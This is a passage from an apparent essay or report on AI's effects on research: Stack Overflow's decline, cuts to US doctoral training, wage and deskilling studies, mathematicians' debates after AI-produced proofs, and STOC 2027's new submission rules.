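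But these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the whole site followed the same pattern as Python, advanced questions fell by almost 90%, from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025, so the more complex knowledge has declined nearly as much as the total.

Programmers may still be solving new problems, but many now work through them in private conversations with an AI, where other people can't read the solution. The company that runs the AI may keep the conversation, but as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, competitors and the public then can't train on it. Answers on Stack Overflow also aren't research results, so the site's decline is better evidence of less sharing than of less discovery.

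### Research jobs, doctoral places and pay

In the United States, the clearest recent cuts to research training had financial causes. The National Science Foundation offered 1,000 new graduate research fellowships in April 2025, about half as many as the year before, and added 500 in June. That October, The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would cut doctoral places in its science division by more than 75% for two years. Harvard faced uncertain federal funding and a higher endowment tax.

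These cuts will reduce the number of new researchers around 2030 regardless of AI, and the drop could easily look like an effect of AI in later statistics. AI's own effect is hard to see yet because of when students apply. Most American students who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied by the previous winter, before AI solved the unit distance problem. Students starting in 2027 will be the first to have applied after the autumn's results.

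Pay gives an earlier sign of how AI might change incentives. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the extra pay for more schooling fell after ChatGPT's release, while the extra pay for experience rose for early-career workers and fell for those later in their careers. The study covers a short period and doesn't forecast long-run wages. If the pattern lasted, it would weaken the financial case for a doctorate, although many researchers already accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere.

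### Losing skills

People could also keep their jobs but become less able to do them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

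The true drop is probably between about 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But patients were not randomly assigned, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

A randomised experiment found a similar problem among people learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI users weren't significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the AI to explain things scored higher than those who let it write the code.

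Neither study followed people for years, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of working scientists. The results matter most for people's ability to check AI's work. Leech and colleagues' count of errors in OpenAI's October papers depended on people who could follow the arguments, and the programmers who delegated the most work learned the least about the code they would have to check.

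### Mathematicians consider their future

Mathematicians have argued about these issues openly since September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Ken Ono, who left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 students and staff that graduates might enter a profession that no longer exists. The audience was angry and kept interrupting with questions. Scott Aaronson had written that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

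Weeks later, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford organized a meeting at the Royal Society in London, which more than 750 people followed online. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026), Green opened the meeting by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat."

AI could weaken the rewards that lead people to work on a problem. Bessis recalls announcing a theorem on the last slide of a talk, without a written proof, in the hope that a younger mathematician would work it out. Nobody did, and Bessis thinks this was because the announcement had left no credit to earn. AI could have this effect on hundreds of problems at once. Bessis adds that the profession gives little credit for definitions or explanations, so the work most clearly left to people does the least for their careers.

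Pagel writes that no human has read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cites Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long. At ten pages a day, that would take 68 years to read. At the same ratio of pages to lines, a readable form of the 76,000-line version would be about 1,100 pages, which would take less than four months. Either version may contain new connections between areas of mathematics, but people would have to find them before they could use them in their own work.

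*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their subject and decide what they want to happen. Braverman, a Princeton professor, thinks deciding which questions matter has always been part of the job, but mathematicians used to be able to rely mostly on the difficulty of the problems to settle it. In Braverman's view, they have to decide deliberately now that proofs are easy to produce, and machines can help them explore the options but can't decide what matters to people.

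Braverman also argues that a society should keep training mathematicians because it can't stay in charge of machines if everyone simply accepts what they produce. Braverman estimates that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so a few years of weak recruitment could make a noticeable difference.

If mathematicians followed Braverman's advice, they would do different research and might produce fewer new proofs, but they would still supply questions and judgements. Scientists in other fields may be changing direction less deliberately, since AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics. C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise* suggests using the same predictive models to identify findings they would not have predicted.

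### Rules that require understanding

Institutions can reward people for understanding their work only if they can tell who understands it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that as AI output comes to resemble careful human work, telling them apart takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Institutions then judge all work the same way, and people who spent years learning a subject lose out to competitors who didn't.

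STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that make this check easier. The organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. The conference makes submissions public under the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

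The rules haven't reduced the number of submissions. The conference's public list had 1,665 in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. A video can show that an author understands a result, but not that the author could have found it, which the organisers don't ask authors to prove. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is surveying theorists about how it should change.
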